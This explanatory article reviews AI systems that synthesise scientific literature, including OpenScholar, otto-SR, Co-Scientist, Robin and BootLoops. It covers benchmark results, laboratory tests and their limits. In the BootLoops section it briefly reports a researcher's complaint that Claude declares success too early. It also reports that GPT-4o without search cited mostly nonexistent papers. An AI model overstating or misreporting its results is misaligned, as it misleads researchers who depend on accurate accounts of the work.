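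The main score comes from 100 questions in computer science. For each one, two experts searched the web and listed the points a good answer must contain, 4.4 on average. An OpenAI model marked the answers, with 60% of the mark for covering these points and 40% for general qualities such as length, expertise and the use of citations.

| System | Score on the 100 questions | Citation score (F1) |
|---|---|---|
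| GPT-4o without search | 45.0 | 0.1 |
| PaperQA2, an earlier literature system | 45.6 | 48.0 |
| GPT-4o with one round of retrieval | 52.4 | 31.1 |
| OpenScholar with the small model | 51.1 | 47.9 |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 57.7 | 39.5 |

*Computer science* (2026), Nature Asia's press release for the published paper, gives OpenScholar's lead as 6.1% over GPT-4o and 5.5% over PaperQA2. These are the small version's leads in the table, in percentage points. The preprint's summary gave 5% and 7%, which don't match the preprint's own results. When GPT-4o wrote OpenScholar's answers, the lead over GPT-4o alone was 12.7 points. More than half of that came from retrieval, since GPT-4o gained 7.4 points when it was only given relevant passages.

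Ranking was the most important of the later steps. Without it, the GPT-4o version's score fell from 57.7 to 52.4, and its citation score fell from 39.5 to 22.9. Leaving out the criticism lowered its score by 2.6 points, and leaving out the citation check lowered it by 2.1. The small model's score hardly changed without the criticism, so a model may need to be fairly capable before its own suggestions help it.

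The comparison probably makes OpenScholar look somewhat better than it is. Its developers ran PaperQA2 themselves and could give it only papers free to download. They also found that the experts often listed background material that the question didn't strictly require. Language models write such material easily, so a system could gain marks without answering the question any better.

Asai and colleagues claim that OpenScholar's citations are as accurate as those of human experts, but the experts scored poorly. A program checked whether each sentence was adequately supported by its citations (recall) and whether each citation supported its sentence and was necessary (precision). The experts' answers scored 41.5% for recall and 44.4% for precision, and the small version of OpenScholar scored 43.2% and 42.5%. The check was too strict, because it treated a sentence as unsupported even when the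 citation in the next sentence covered it, so we can't tell from these scores how many of the citations a careful reader would accept.

### Invented citations

Without search, GPT-4o had to cite papers from memory. In computer science it listed an average of 5.7 papers per answer, and 78.7% of them did not exist. In biomedicine the share was 94.8%, though the preprint's summary and the press release both give a range of 78% to 90%. Even when a paper was real, its abstract usually didn't support the claim it was cited for.

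A model's training data contains millions of references, so it learns very well what a reference looks like, but it does not retain most individual titles or other rare facts. It can therefore produce a plausible title on the right subject more easily than a real one.

OpenScholar invented no papers in the same test, since its citations point to passages its search found. It can still cite a real paper for a claim the paper doesn't support. Expert readers also noticed that it sometimes missed the most relevant papers, and its answers can contain factual errors, especially with the small model. The GPT-4o figures come from a 2024 model working without search, so they are a poor guide to a current assistant that looks up papers before it answers.

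### How often experts preferred the system's answers

For another 108 questions, experts (PhD students and postdoctoral researchers) wrote full answers, spending an average of 56 minutes on each. They could use ordinary search engines but not language models. Sixteen experts then compared these answers with the systems' answers. Many of these experts had also written answers, but none judged their own questions.

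| System | System's answer preferred | Tie | Expert's answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 70.0% | 6.8% | 23.2% |
| OpenScholar with the small model | 50.8% | 12.3% | 36.9% |
| GPT-4o without search | 31.9% | 13.8% | 54.2% |

The judges liked OpenScholar's answers mostly because they covered more, but the answers were also much longer. According to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’*, answers from OpenScholar's two versions averaged 1,447 and 706 words in the published study, while the experts' averaged 424. Asai and colleagues had used GPT-4o to shorten 50 of OpenScholar's answers to about 333 words to test whether length explained the preference. The judges still rated the shortened answers as good as the experts' or better 75% of the time, so length was not the main reason.

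A bigger weakness is that the judges spent only about five minutes on each comparison, on average, which is enough time to see which answer covers more but not to open a dozen papers and check what they say. They rated coverage, relevance, organization and usefulness, and Asai and colleagues warn that they may have paid more attention to the writing than to whether the facts and citations were right. The preferences are good evidence that researchers found the answers useful, but weaker evidence that the answers were correct.

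### Newer assistants

OpenScholar has since become part of a larger research assistant called Asta, according to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026). Ai2 also replaced the 100 computer science questions with a new test, ScholarQA-CS2. *AstaBench* (2025) reports scores on it for Asta and several commercial products.

| System | Language model | Score | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asta | GPT-5 | 85.9 | $1.10 |
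| SciSpace Deep Review | Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.6 | not given |
| OpenAI Deep Research | several models | 79.4 | $1.80 |
| Asta | GPT-4o mini | 78.5 | $0.01 |
| General-purpose agent | GPT-4.1 | 70.1 | $0.73 |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | several models | 67.3 | $0.42 |
| General-purpose agent | GPT-4o | 53.3 | $0.10 |

These scores can't be compared with the earlier ones because the test is different. Ai2 designed both the test and Asta, which may have helped Asta, though its lead over SciSpace is within the margin of error. The procedure made a large difference. Asta with GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, scored 25 points higher than a general-purpose agent with the full GPT-4o. A better model also helped. The general-purpose agent gained almost 17 points when it used GPT-4.1 instead. All of these models have successors, which would probably do better.

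*DeepScholar-Bench* (2025) marks research reports, including those by OpenAI's o3-deep-research, separately for whether they cover the relevant papers and whether their citations support the text, because a single score can hide a weakness in either. In Asai and colleagues' results, for example, PaperQA2 had a higher citation precision (53.1%) than OpenScholar or the human experts, but its answers averaged only 167 words and about three papers.

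*DeepScholar-Bench* uses two OpenAI models as judges, so its results also depend on how well those models distinguish good citations from bad ones. Asai and colleagues compared a different judge model with human experts and found that its marks for coverage or organization matched the experts' exactly only about half the time, though when they differed, it was usually by just one mark.

### PaperQA2 and the search for contradictions

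PaperQA2 came out in September 2024, two months before the OpenScholar preprint. Its developers at FutureHouse, a San Francisco research organization, ran their own comparisons with people. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024) reports that PaperQA2 beat human experts at answering questions about the scientific literature, and that its summaries were on average more factual than Wikipedia's. It cost one to three dollars per question.

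FutureHouse also used PaperQA2 in a program called ContraCrow, which took claims from biology papers and searched for other papers that contradicted them. It found between two and three contradictions per paper on average, and human experts agreed with about 70% of them. That figure doesn't measure how many contradictions the program missed.

Contradictions are harder to find than material for a summary. Someone who asks how to cool a nanoparticle has already named the subject of the papers to look for, but someone checking a paper for contradictions doesn't know which of its claims other papers contradict, or whether any do. The reader must also make sure that two papers really disagree. If one reports that a drug lowers blood pressure and another reports that it doesn't, both may be right if the first study used twice the dose. One expert who took many of FutureHouse's tests volunteered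 that finding contradictions was the hardest task.

Once a program has found a real contradiction, someone still has to decide which paper to believe. PaperQA2's results on finding contradictions don't show whether it could make that decision.

### Automated systematic reviews

Medical researchers have a formal procedure, called a systematic review, for working out what many studies show together. They search for every study on a question, discard those that don't meet fixed criteria, extract the results and assess how far each study can be trusted. This takes 67 weeks on average, according to *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025). Cochrane, an international non-profit, publishes some of the most respected reviews.

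Christian Cao of the University of Toronto and his colleagues built otto-SR, a set of language-model agents that does most of this work. Their preprint's abstract, which infoDOCKET (2025) reprinted, compares it with the usual practice of having two people do each task.

| | otto-SR | People |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant studies correctly kept | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Irrelevant studies correctly rejected | 97.9% | 98.1% |
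| Data extracted correctly | 93.1% | 79.7% |

People wrongly discarded about 18% of the relevant studies, and otto-SR discarded about 3% (first row). According to a conference abstract, *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, the screening test covered 32,357 records from five reviews, and the extraction test covered 4,495 pieces of data from seven. The people were graduate-level researchers, and experienced Cochrane reviewers might have done better.

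Cao and his colleagues then had otto-SR repeat and update twelve Cochrane reviews in two days, which they estimated would have taken people about twelve years of work. A later version of the preprint, also titled *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, reports that otto-SR found 114 eligible studies where the original reviewers had found 64. Some of the extra studies may be newer than the original reviews. The new data changed the conclusions of three reviews. In two, an effect became statistically significant, meaning chance alone was unlikely to explain it, and in the third, an effect lost its significance. These results show what otto-SR can do with human help, because two people checked its output before the team calculated them.

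Price (2025), in *AI Slashes Time to Produce Gold-Standard Medical Reviews*, noted that *Nature* covered the preprint under a headline that added "But Sceptics Urge Caution". Outside researchers have also been more cautious than the developers. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, a survey, concludes that language models can write good search queries but can't yet search or screen studies on their own reliably enough for a systematic review. It also describes an older language-processing tool whose results were 88% relevant but included only 40% of what it should have found. That might be good enough for an overview of a subject, but in a systematic review the missing 60% could reverse the conclusion.

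The survey drew on only six studies of searching and screening, and some of the tools in them are much older than otto-SR. But otto-SR's figures come from its own developers, so an independent team would need to repeat the tests on other reviews to settle whether the system performs that well.

### Deciding which studies to believe

There is fairly strong evidence that machines can compile what papers say, at least when someone checks the result, but much less evidence that they can judge which papers to believe. OpenScholar's ranking favours often-cited papers, and a paper with poor methods can still be cited often.

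The later otto-SR preprint does report one test of judgement. The system filled in standard checklists for whether a study's design might have biased its results, and its developers compared its ratings with those of human reviewers. Agreement was 0.98 for randomized trials, 0.95 for observational studies and 0.74 for studies of diagnostic tests, where 1 is perfect agreement. This suggests that a model can apply explicit criteria much as trained people do, but it doesn't show that the model would give a weak study less weight when drawing a conclusion.

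Polzak and colleagues, at Stanford University, tested whether language models reach the same conclusions as expert reviewers. They took 284 findings from 100 Cochrane reviews and gave 24 models the studies behind each one, so that the models didn't have to search. One question was whether closing a hole in the heart with a device prevents more strokes than medication. The models had to choose "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data". The reviewers had found no difference.

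The best model, DeepSeek V3, agreed with the reviewers 62.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 did so 60.4% of the time. Models did best when a treatment had a clear effect in one direction. They did worst when the reviewers had called the effect uncertain, because they tended to choose a more definite answer. They also agreed less often when the reviewers had rated the evidence as weak. Polzak and colleagues concluded that the models lacked scientific scepticism.

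They supported this by comparing DeepSeek V3's accuracy with how far the individual studies agreed with the review. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study supported the reviewers' conclusion and 41% of the time when none did. This is weaker evidence of a lack of scepticism than it looks, because DeepSeek V3 also judged which conclusion each study supported. If it misread the studies one at a time, it would probably misread them together. A review can also reach a conclusion that none of its studies supports alone, since several small trials may each be inconclusive but show a clear effect when their data are pooled. Some of the errors may therefore have been failures to combine numbers.

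The models also had less information than the reviewers. Polzak and colleagues could supply the full text of only 114 of the 329 studies. They gave the models abstracts for the rest, and abstracts often leave out the details that would reveal a poor design. On the other hand, the reviews were already public, so some of the answers may have been in the models' training data.

All 24 models date from before June 2025, so current ones may do better. But among the models tested, those that wrote out long reasoning were not consistently more accurate, increasing size beyond 70 billion parameters made little difference, and additional training on medical text usually made the results worse. Polzak and colleagues also told the models to describe each study's design and participants and grade the strength of its evidence before answering. The models still did much worse when the studies disagreed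 with the reviewers' conclusion.

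## New hypotheses from published papers: from fish oil to Co-Scientist

The studies in a systematic review all address one question, so a reviewer knows which papers to compare. Other conclusions depend on combining papers from separate fields, whose researchers have no reason to read each other's work. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, published the best-known example in 1986.

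Swanson's hypothesis concerned Raynaud's disease, in which small blood vessels in the fingers and toes tighten in the cold and the skin turns white and numb. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* describes the two sets of papers he compared. Papers on Raynaud's reported that patients tended to have thick blood and platelets (the cell fragments that form clots) that clumped together easily. Papers on fish oil reported that it contains a fatty acid that makes blood thinner and platelets less likely to clump. Swanson concluded that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, although no published paper had made the connection.

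He called such conclusions "undiscovered public knowledge", according to *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*. Anyone could have read both sets of papers, but the two groups of researchers worked without knowing of each other, and their literatures had no articles in common. Swanson described the pattern with three letters:

Raynaud's disease (A) – thick blood and clumping platelets (B) – fish oil (C)

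Some papers connect A with B and others connect B with C, but nobody has yet connected A with C. Kale (A), calcium (B) and osteoporosis (C) fit this pattern.

A search can start from one end of the chain or from both. In open discovery, the searcher knows only A and looks for an unknown C. In closed discovery, the searcher already suspects that A and C are related and looks for a B that would explain it. *EpiphaNet* describes Swanson's search as if it were open, saying that he began with papers on Raynaud's, noticed a few reports of thick blood and stiff red cells, then searched for papers on blood whose titles did not mention Raynaud's, and came upon fish oil. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* states that he did not use open discovery here. If that is right, Swanson already had fish oil in mind, and the most famous example of the method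 is a case of closed discovery, which is easier.

Medical experiments confirmed the hypothesis two years later, according to *Supervised Learning Based Hypothesis Generation from Biomedical Literature*. In the best-known trial, published in 1989, Ralph DiGiacomo and colleagues gave 32 patients either fish oil or olive oil. Fish oil delayed attacks in the cold for patients who had Raynaud's on its own, but not for those who had it because of another disease. The result is encouraging for a hypothesis that came from reading article titles, but one trial of 32 people isn't enough to establish that fish oil works.

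Swanson then published a paper in 1988 that listed eleven indirect links between migraine and magnesium. For example, magnesium affects how blood vessels contract and how platelets clump, and researchers had associated both with migraine. Eleven links make a stronger case than one, but they don't show that magnesium prevents migraines. In one trial published in 1996, patients who took magnesium had fewer attacks than those who took a placebo, but in another published that year, they did no better.

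### More links than anyone can test

A computer can carry out the A-B-C search automatically, but it finds far too many connections. Suppose papers connect a disease with 200 terms, and each of those terms with 200 others. That gives 40,000 paths from the disease to a possible treatment, almost all of them worthless. Some B terms, such as "blood" or "inflammation", are too general to be informative. Others link the disease to something that would make it worse. For example, the term "blood viscosity" leads to substances that thicken the blood as well as those that thin it. *MKEM*, a paper on automating Swanson's method, notes that the pattern depends only on the form of the statements, not on what A, B and C mean.

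A program therefore has to rank the candidates. *Extending the mutual information measure* tried two ways of doing this on Swanson's own cases.

| Position in the list of candidates | Fish oil, for Raynaud's | Magnesium, for migraine |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked by number of shared links | 1,025th | 166th |
| Ranked by a statistical measure of association | 1,512th | 458th |

Fish oil came after more than a thousand other entries on the first list. Testing each one might take a laboratory experiment or a trial, so a list this long is of little practical use. Counting shared links also tends to favour subjects that appear in many papers, because they have more links to share, while an overlooked connection may have only a few papers behind it.

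Swanson coped with the numbers by reading and using his judgement. He could see that thick blood and a remedy for it belong together, which a count of shared terms doesn't show. Language models can read the papers in much the same way, so developers began to use them for the selection as well as the search. *Nature* published papers on two such systems in May 2026, Google's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin.

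### How Co-Scientist produces and ranks hypotheses

A scientist gives Co-Scientist a research goal in ordinary language, along with any limits on the methods or the answer. A supervising program then divides the work among six kinds of agents. The versions that Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) tested in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* all ran on Google's Gemini 2.0.

- Generation agents search the web for papers and propose hypotheses, partly by simulating debates between scientists.
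- Reflection agents act as reviewers. They check whether a hypothesis is plausible, whether someone has already published it, and whether it explains existing observations better than the current account.
- Ranking agents compare hypotheses two at a time and pick a winner.
- Proximity agents group similar hypotheses and remove duplicates.
- Evolution agents rewrite the highest-ranked hypotheses, combine them or simplify them, and enter the new versions in the competition.
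- Meta-review agents look for faults that keep recurring in the reviews and pass them on to the other agents as advice.

The rankings use Elo ratings, which chess federations use for players. A win raises a hypothesis's rating, and it rises more if the opponent had a higher rating. In the usual form of the system, the probability that hypothesis 1 beats hypothesis 2 depends on the difference between their ratings, R₁ and R₂:

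P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of the time. In such a tournament, a judge only has to decide which of two ideas is better, which is easier than scoring several hundred ideas consistently.

Across 203 research goals, the ratings rose steadily as the system spent more time on a goal. A language model decided every match, so the ratings show that it favored later hypotheses but are only weak evidence that the ideas improved.

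Gottweis and colleagues also asked human experts to compare Co-Scientist with three general-purpose language models on eleven of these goals. The experts ranked the four answers from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would give each system an average of 2.5, so the experts can't have agreed very strongly. They rated Co-Scientist's ideas 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. Gottweis and colleagues accept that the comparison was too small for reliable conclusions. They had to test some of the ideas in a laboratory to get better evidence.

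### From thirty leukaemia drugs to one

The main test was to find existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Reusing a drug saves years because doctors already know how safe it is. Gottweis and colleagues gave Co-Scientist a list of 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer. Cancer specialists chose five of its thirty highest-ranked suggestions for this leukaemia, and the researchers tested them on leukaemia cells grown in dishes.

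Binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin reduced the cells' survival. The other two drugs, pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate, had little or no effect. Binimetinib, a melanoma drug, worked at very low doses in three of the four types of leukaemia cell.

Each of these three drugs already had some evidence behind it, so the successes were not new ideas. Doctors had even tried binimetinib in an earlier trial of patients with this leukaemia. Those patients had a particular mutation and had already had many treatments, and the drug did little for them. Co-Scientist proposed giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead, but experiments on cells in a dish can't show whether that would work.

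The researchers therefore asked the system for drugs that nobody had tried against this leukaemia, even in a laboratory. This time they gave it no outside data or expert comments while it worked. Specialists picked three drugs from the top of its list, and one, KIRA6, killed leukaemia cells. The table gives the concentration needed to halve growth, so a lower number means a stronger effect.

| Cells | KIRA6 needed, nanomolar |
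|---|---|
| KG-1a leukaemia | 10 |
| NOMO-1 leukaemia | 144 |
| TK6, not leukaemia | 180 |
| HL-60 leukaemia | 870 |
| MOLM-13 leukaemia | 1,750 |

A useful cancer drug has to harm cancer cells at doses that spare healthy ones. KIRA6 was 18 times as potent in KG-1a leukaemia cells as in the comparison cells. For NOMO-1 the difference was slight, and the other two types of leukaemia cell survived doses that harmed the comparison cells. KIRA6 is a research compound that no regulator has approved, so it lacks the safety record that makes reusing approved drugs attractive.

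Proposing KIRA6 required only a short inference. Other researchers had already considered a protein called IRE1α as a target in this kind of leukaemia, and Co-Scientist added a compound that blocks it. In its own review, the system rated the idea moderately novel, which seems fair.

Gottweis and colleagues also tested seven combinations of two or three drugs that Co-Scientist had proposed. The drugs consistently strengthened each other's effects in five of the combinations in MOLM-13 cells and three in KG-1a cells, but only two combinations worked this way in both. In a separate project on liver scarring, specialists picked three of the system's proposed targets, and drugs against two of them reduced scarring in small clumps of human liver tissue. One of these drugs was vorinostat, which American doctors already use against cancer.

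### Robin and dry macular degeneration

FutureHouse, the organization behind PaperQA2, built Robin, which proposes drugs, analyses the laboratory results and uses them to propose more drugs. The figures below come from the preprint *Robin* by Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025).

They argue that medicine is full of connections like Swanson's. Researchers understood by 2010 how the cancer drug dabrafenib acts, and the same action is why it can protect hearing. But nobody discovered this second use until about ten years later, when a laboratory screened large numbers of drugs. For ketamine, 22 years passed between the central finding and the drug's new use.

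Robin's test case was dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness in old age. (Some press reports named a different disease.) The search went as follows:

1. Robin received the name of the disease, reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms that might cause it.
2. It ranked them and chose one. A layer of cells behind the retina normally swallows and digests worn-out material from the light-sensing cells, and in this disease it does so poorly. Robin suggested looking for a drug that makes these cells swallow more.
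3. It reviewed about 400 more papers, proposed 30 drugs and ranked them.
4. The researchers tested the five highest-ranked candidates on retinal cells in the laboratory. One, Y-27632, increased the swallowing.
5. Robin recommended measuring which genes the drug switched on. The researchers did this, and Robin's analysis found three times the normal activity in ABCA1, a gene that helps cells get rid of fats.
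6. Robin proposed more drugs, and the researchers tested ten of them. Ripasudil, an eye drop that Japanese doctors prescribe for glaucoma, worked better than Y-27632.

Steps 2 to 4 follow Swanson's pattern, with the disease as A, poor swallowing as B and Y-27632 as C. Ghareeb and colleagues looked for the origin of the idea and found that Robin had read a single paper showing that Y-27632 helps sluggish retinal cells from human donors swallow more. The link between B and C had therefore already been published for almost the same cells. Ghareeb and colleagues say others had suggested drugs of this class for the wet form of the disease, which involves leaking blood vessels, but Robin was the first to suggest them for the dry form because of their effect on swallowing.

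Robin first chose a mechanism and then read widely about it, so one relevant paper was enough for it to find the connection. Ranking connections by their number of shared links would probably have put this one far down the list.

Robin's figures warrant more caution than its idea. Its analysis put ripasudil's effect at 7.5 times the level in untreated cells, but a human analysis of the same data gave 1.75 times. Both show an increase, but a difference that large could decide whether a company thinks a drug is worth pursuing. In this kind of experiment, the analyst must decide which signals come from single living cells and which from debris, and the result depends heavily on that choice. Robin can run ten separate analyses and combine them, which guards against an unusual run but not against a mistake that most of the runs share.

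### Missing comparisons and human choices

Pharmaceutical researchers have long used computers to look for new uses for old drugs, drawing on networks of genes and proteins, the shapes of molecules, and patient records. Gottweis and colleagues compared Co-Scientist with general-purpose language models and with experts' best guesses, but not with any of these specialized methods. They also didn't test five drugs that specialists had picked from the same list without Co-Scientist's help. Many substances kill cancer cells in a dish, so three successes out of five may be excellent or ordinary. The missing comparison matters more than the small number of drugs, because testing more drugs without it would leave the same doubt.

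People also made many of the decisions. They chose the diseases, and in the leukaemia test they used their own knowledge of the cancer to choose which of the thirty drugs to try. That choice deserves some of the credit for the three successes, but the experiment can't show how much. Researchers testing Robin's ideas gave the cells fluorescent beads to swallow instead of the material Robin had proposed, because they had the beads to hand. They carried out all the experiments, since Robin writes only an outline of a procedure. Experts also had to word the instructions for its data analysis carefully to get reliable results.

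Neither ripasudil nor KIRA6 has yet been through a trial for its proposed use, whereas Swanson's fish oil has. Cells in a dish have no liver to break a drug down and no immune system, and most drugs that work in dishes fail in patients.

Co-Scientist's reading was limited too. It relied on papers that are free to read, so it could miss earlier work behind a paywall. It also rarely saw failed experiments, because researchers seldom publish them, so a drug that three laboratories have tried without success may look untried. Gottweis and colleagues also warn that the system can build on published findings that are wrong, a weakness it shares with OpenScholar and the systematic-review programs.

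### BootLoops: the same mathematics in different fields

Swanson's B was a property of blood that two groups of papers both mentioned. Two fields can also share a mathematical problem but no vocabulary, and then a search for matching terms will not connect them. Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist and visiting researcher at Anthropic, built a toolkit called BootLoops to exploit such connections. Schwartz (2026) argues in *BootLoops* that exact methods often exist for quantities that scientists only estimate, but in fields so distant that few people know both; a language model has read about all these fields.

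Claude chooses and runs the programs in the toolkit and writes new ones when needed. Ordinary code calculates every number, so a made-up figure can't get into a result the way a made-up reference can get into an essay.

The project began with Feynman integrals, which physicists use to predict what happens when particles collide. Each involves polynomials raised to various powers. Statisticians meet the same kind of expression when they compare two explanations of some data. Schwartz illustrates this with a coin that lands heads eight times in ten tosses. If the coin is fair, the probability of that exact sequence is

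(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1024

If the coin has an unknown bias x, and every value of x is equally likely beforehand, the probability is an average over all the values:

∫₀¹ x⁸(1 − x)² dx = 8! × 2! / 11! = 1/495

The second explanation makes the data about 2.1 times as probable, which is only weak evidence that the coin is biased. The polynomials in this integral are x and 1 − x, and their powers are the numbers of heads and tails.

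Biologists face a harder version of this problem when they use DNA to work out how species are related. For four species, they have to average over the lengths of the family tree's five branches, and for thirty years they have estimated this average by random sampling. In the simplest models, the physicists' methods give the average as an exact fraction. Exact values can show that two trees are equally well supported, while sampling gives two slightly different numbers even when the true values are identical. UA.News' *BootLoops helped prepare 36 scientific preprints*, which summarizes a report in *Science News*, mentions such an exact tie between two possible trees for humans, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans.

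### Where to draw the line between two Medicare ratings

Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, gives private insurance plans between one and five stars. Plans receive a score for each measure of quality, and four cut points divide the scores into five groups. The rule defines the best cut points as those that minimize the sum of the squared differences between each score and its group's average, which keeps the scores within each group close together.

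In an invented example of what can go wrong, four plans with scores of 70, 73, 75 and 78 are divided into two groups. The cut can go in three places.

| Lower group | Higher group | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 73, 75, 78 | 12.67 |
| 70, 73 | 75, 78 | 9.00 |
| 70, 73, 75 | 78 | 12.67 |

The middle row is the best, but one common shortcut misses it. The shortcut starts with every score in its own group and keeps joining the two groups whose merger adds least to the sum. It joins 73 and 75 first, because they are closest, and never separates them again. It must then add 70 or 78 to the pair, and either choice gives a sum of 12.67. If it adds 70, the plan that scored 75 ends up in the lower group, although the rule puts it in the higher one.

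With four plans, anyone can check every possibility. With 500 plans and five groups, there are about 2.5 billion ways to place the cuts. Schwartz notes that Medicare's calculations rely on shortcuts that may stop before they reach the minimum, and that an exact method has existed since 1958. It builds the answer from smaller ones. Let S(k, j) be the smallest possible sum when the lowest j scores form k groups, and let c(i + 1, j) be the sum for a single group containing scores i + 1 to j. Then

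S(k, j) = the minimum over i of [S(k − 1, i) + c(i + 1, j)]

The method tries every starting point for the last group and, for each one, looks up the best arrangement of everything below it, which it has already worked out. For 500 plans this takes fewer than 400,000 comparisons, and the result is always the minimum.

This inference combines a text on how Medicare rates plans with another on how to divide a list of numbers. Together they imply that an exact rating is possible. This is much easier to confirm than a medical hypothesis, because anyone with the scores can repeat the calculation. Insurers with higher ratings receive larger payments, so small changes in the cut points can shift large sums. According to UA.News, the preprint on the ratings estimates that the best cut points could have saved taxpayers about a billion dollars over 2025 to 2027. Insurers would have lost what taxpayers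 saved, so the saving is as much a transfer as a gain.

### Correct results that experts shrugged at

The toolkit computed thirty Feynman integrals. Fifteen agreed with published results, and Schwartz could find no earlier calculation of the other fifteen. After three months, the project had produced 36 manuscripts in 18 fields, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Great At Science But Not At Being A Scientist*. They include a study of 5.7 billion pairs of human mutations and a database of word stress in 6,072 languages. The manuscripts are preprints, and few outsiders have had time to examine them.

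Schwartz found that Claude's results were often correct but unremarkable. An ecologist told him that one of them would probably "be met with a shrug", then helped turn it into a better model of how trees live and die. Schwartz admitted that he could judge Claude's claims in physics but tended to agree with them in fields he didn't know. He also complained that Claude declares success too early and can't be trusted to decide what is interesting. UA.News adds that the toolkit tends to draw on older, frequently cited research, which could make it miss recent problems and the obscure papers where connections like Swanson's are most likely to go unnoticed.

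A shared formula doesn't guarantee that a method will work in its new field. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that two fields may use similar terms for things they define and measure differently. BLAZE, the system it describes, records for each proposed transfer what the original field assumes, where the new field differs, what evidence would be enough, and what result would make the researchers give up the idea. Experts from both fields have the final say, even over a majority vote among the agents. The Medicare example passes such a check easily because the rule is itself mathematical, whereas a model of a forest also has to match the real forest.

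### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

A connection counts as an inference only if nobody has already published it, which is surprisingly hard to establish. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, and Thomas Bloom, a mathematician in Manchester, runs a website that lists which are open.

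Bloom called the announcement a dramatic misrepresentation. On his site, "open" meant that he personally didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers, some decades old, that already contained the answers. Weil deleted his post.

GPT-5's search was still useful, because a paper may solve a problem without naming Erdős, or in different terminology, so finding it requires some grasp of the mathematics. But each answer was complete in one text, so this was retrieval, as when OpenScholar finds a paper. Swanson's conclusion about fish oil, by contrast, was in none of the papers he read. Language models have since also produced proofs of Erdős problems for which mathematicians could find no earlier solution, so the episode is little evidence of what they can prove now. Claiming that nobody has published a result is a claim about every paper in existence, and a search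 that misses the relevant paper makes an old result look new. The claim that Robin was first with ripasudil depends on such a search.

Another of Co-Scientist's tests falls between finding and inferring. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London study pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. They had discovered, but not yet published, how one family of these pieces gets into so many species. Its members make their own protein shells and attach tails from different viruses that infect bacteria, and the tail determines which species they can enter. The researchers gave Co-Scientist the question and a little background, and within two days it produced the same explanation as its top-ranked hypothesis.

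Since the explanation was unpublished, the system can't simply have found it. But the group's 2023 paper, which Co-Scientist had access to, described the elements taking tails from viruses. Penadés told *New Scientist* that all the pieces had already been published separately and that the system had put them together. That makes it a real inference across sources, although the pieces were closely related and the researchers already knew which question was worth asking.

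### Dwarkesh Patel's question

In an interview quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why such cases had been so rare. He said that language models have "basically the entire corpus of human knowledge memorized", yet had not made one new connection that led to a discovery. He thought that even a moderately intelligent person who remembered so much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a cure. His example follows Swanson's pattern, with the symptom as B.

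Part of the answer is that models remember less than the question assumes. An overlooked connection is most likely to depend on facts that appeared in only one or two places, and models seldom retain those. Patel's well-read person also thinks about things at odd moments, while a model does nothing until someone prompts it.

The economist Tyler Cowen joked in 2023 that the models had probably made such connections and that people just hadn't asked them. By 2025 he was less sure. One reader on Patel's website blamed the chat format, in which a model usually gets a short question and almost no background. Co-Scientist and Robin support this explanation to some extent, since they got more out of ordinary language models by using long searches, repeated criticism and a precise goal.

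In *AI can obviously create new knowledge*, Masley argues that combining existing information counts as creating new knowledge. He thinks models can generate a great deal of it by combining very different facts, even if their training may prevent them from forming radically new concepts. Swanson's case supports this view, because everything in it except the conclusion was already public, and few people would deny that Swanson had learned something.

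In *AI Daydreaming*, Gwern took Patel's comparison with people more literally. He proposed a program that runs in the background and picks pairs of ideas at random. One model would look for a connection between them, and a second would discard the uninteresting results. This would be expensive because nearly all the pairs would lead to nothing, but he suggested developers could recover the cost by training later, cheaper models on the few good ideas.

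Patel's question was fair when he asked it, but it needs rewording after 2026. Robin connected a published fact about retinal cells with a disease that apparently nobody had linked to it, and an experiment supported the connection. Whether that is a discovery depends on whether ripasudil helps patients. But in every medical case a person had first named the disease, and Patel was asking about a machine that notices a cure without being told where to look. BootLoops came closer, since Claude searched many fields for problems that its tools could solve. It found plenty, but experts had to tell Schwartz which ones mattered. Gwern's program would need a critic that could make that judgment for millions of random pairs without experts.

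## Naming an unknown person from scattered records

Some inferences from multiple sources concern a single fact about the past, such as who drew a picture, and one old document can settle them. On 24 November 2026, Mark Humphries, a historian at Wilfrid Laurier University in Canada, described such a case in *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery* (Humphries, 2026). He had spent many hours trying to discover who filled an anonymous sketchbook in 1808. GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model he was testing before its release, gave him a name in 22 minutes.

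### The sketchbook and the prompt

Humphries came across the sketchbook in 2022 in the catalogue of Yale University's Beinecke Library, which had bought it from an antiquarian bookseller two years earlier. Of the sketchbook's 84 pages, 34 contain drawings or watercolours of a journey from Montreal to Fort William, a trading post on Lake Superior, and back. The artist labelled most of the pictures but dated only three. The book opens with the coast of Newfoundland, seen from a passing ship. Later pages show churches and fortifications in what is now Quebec, and the Chaudière Falls, in present-day Ottawa, on 8 June.

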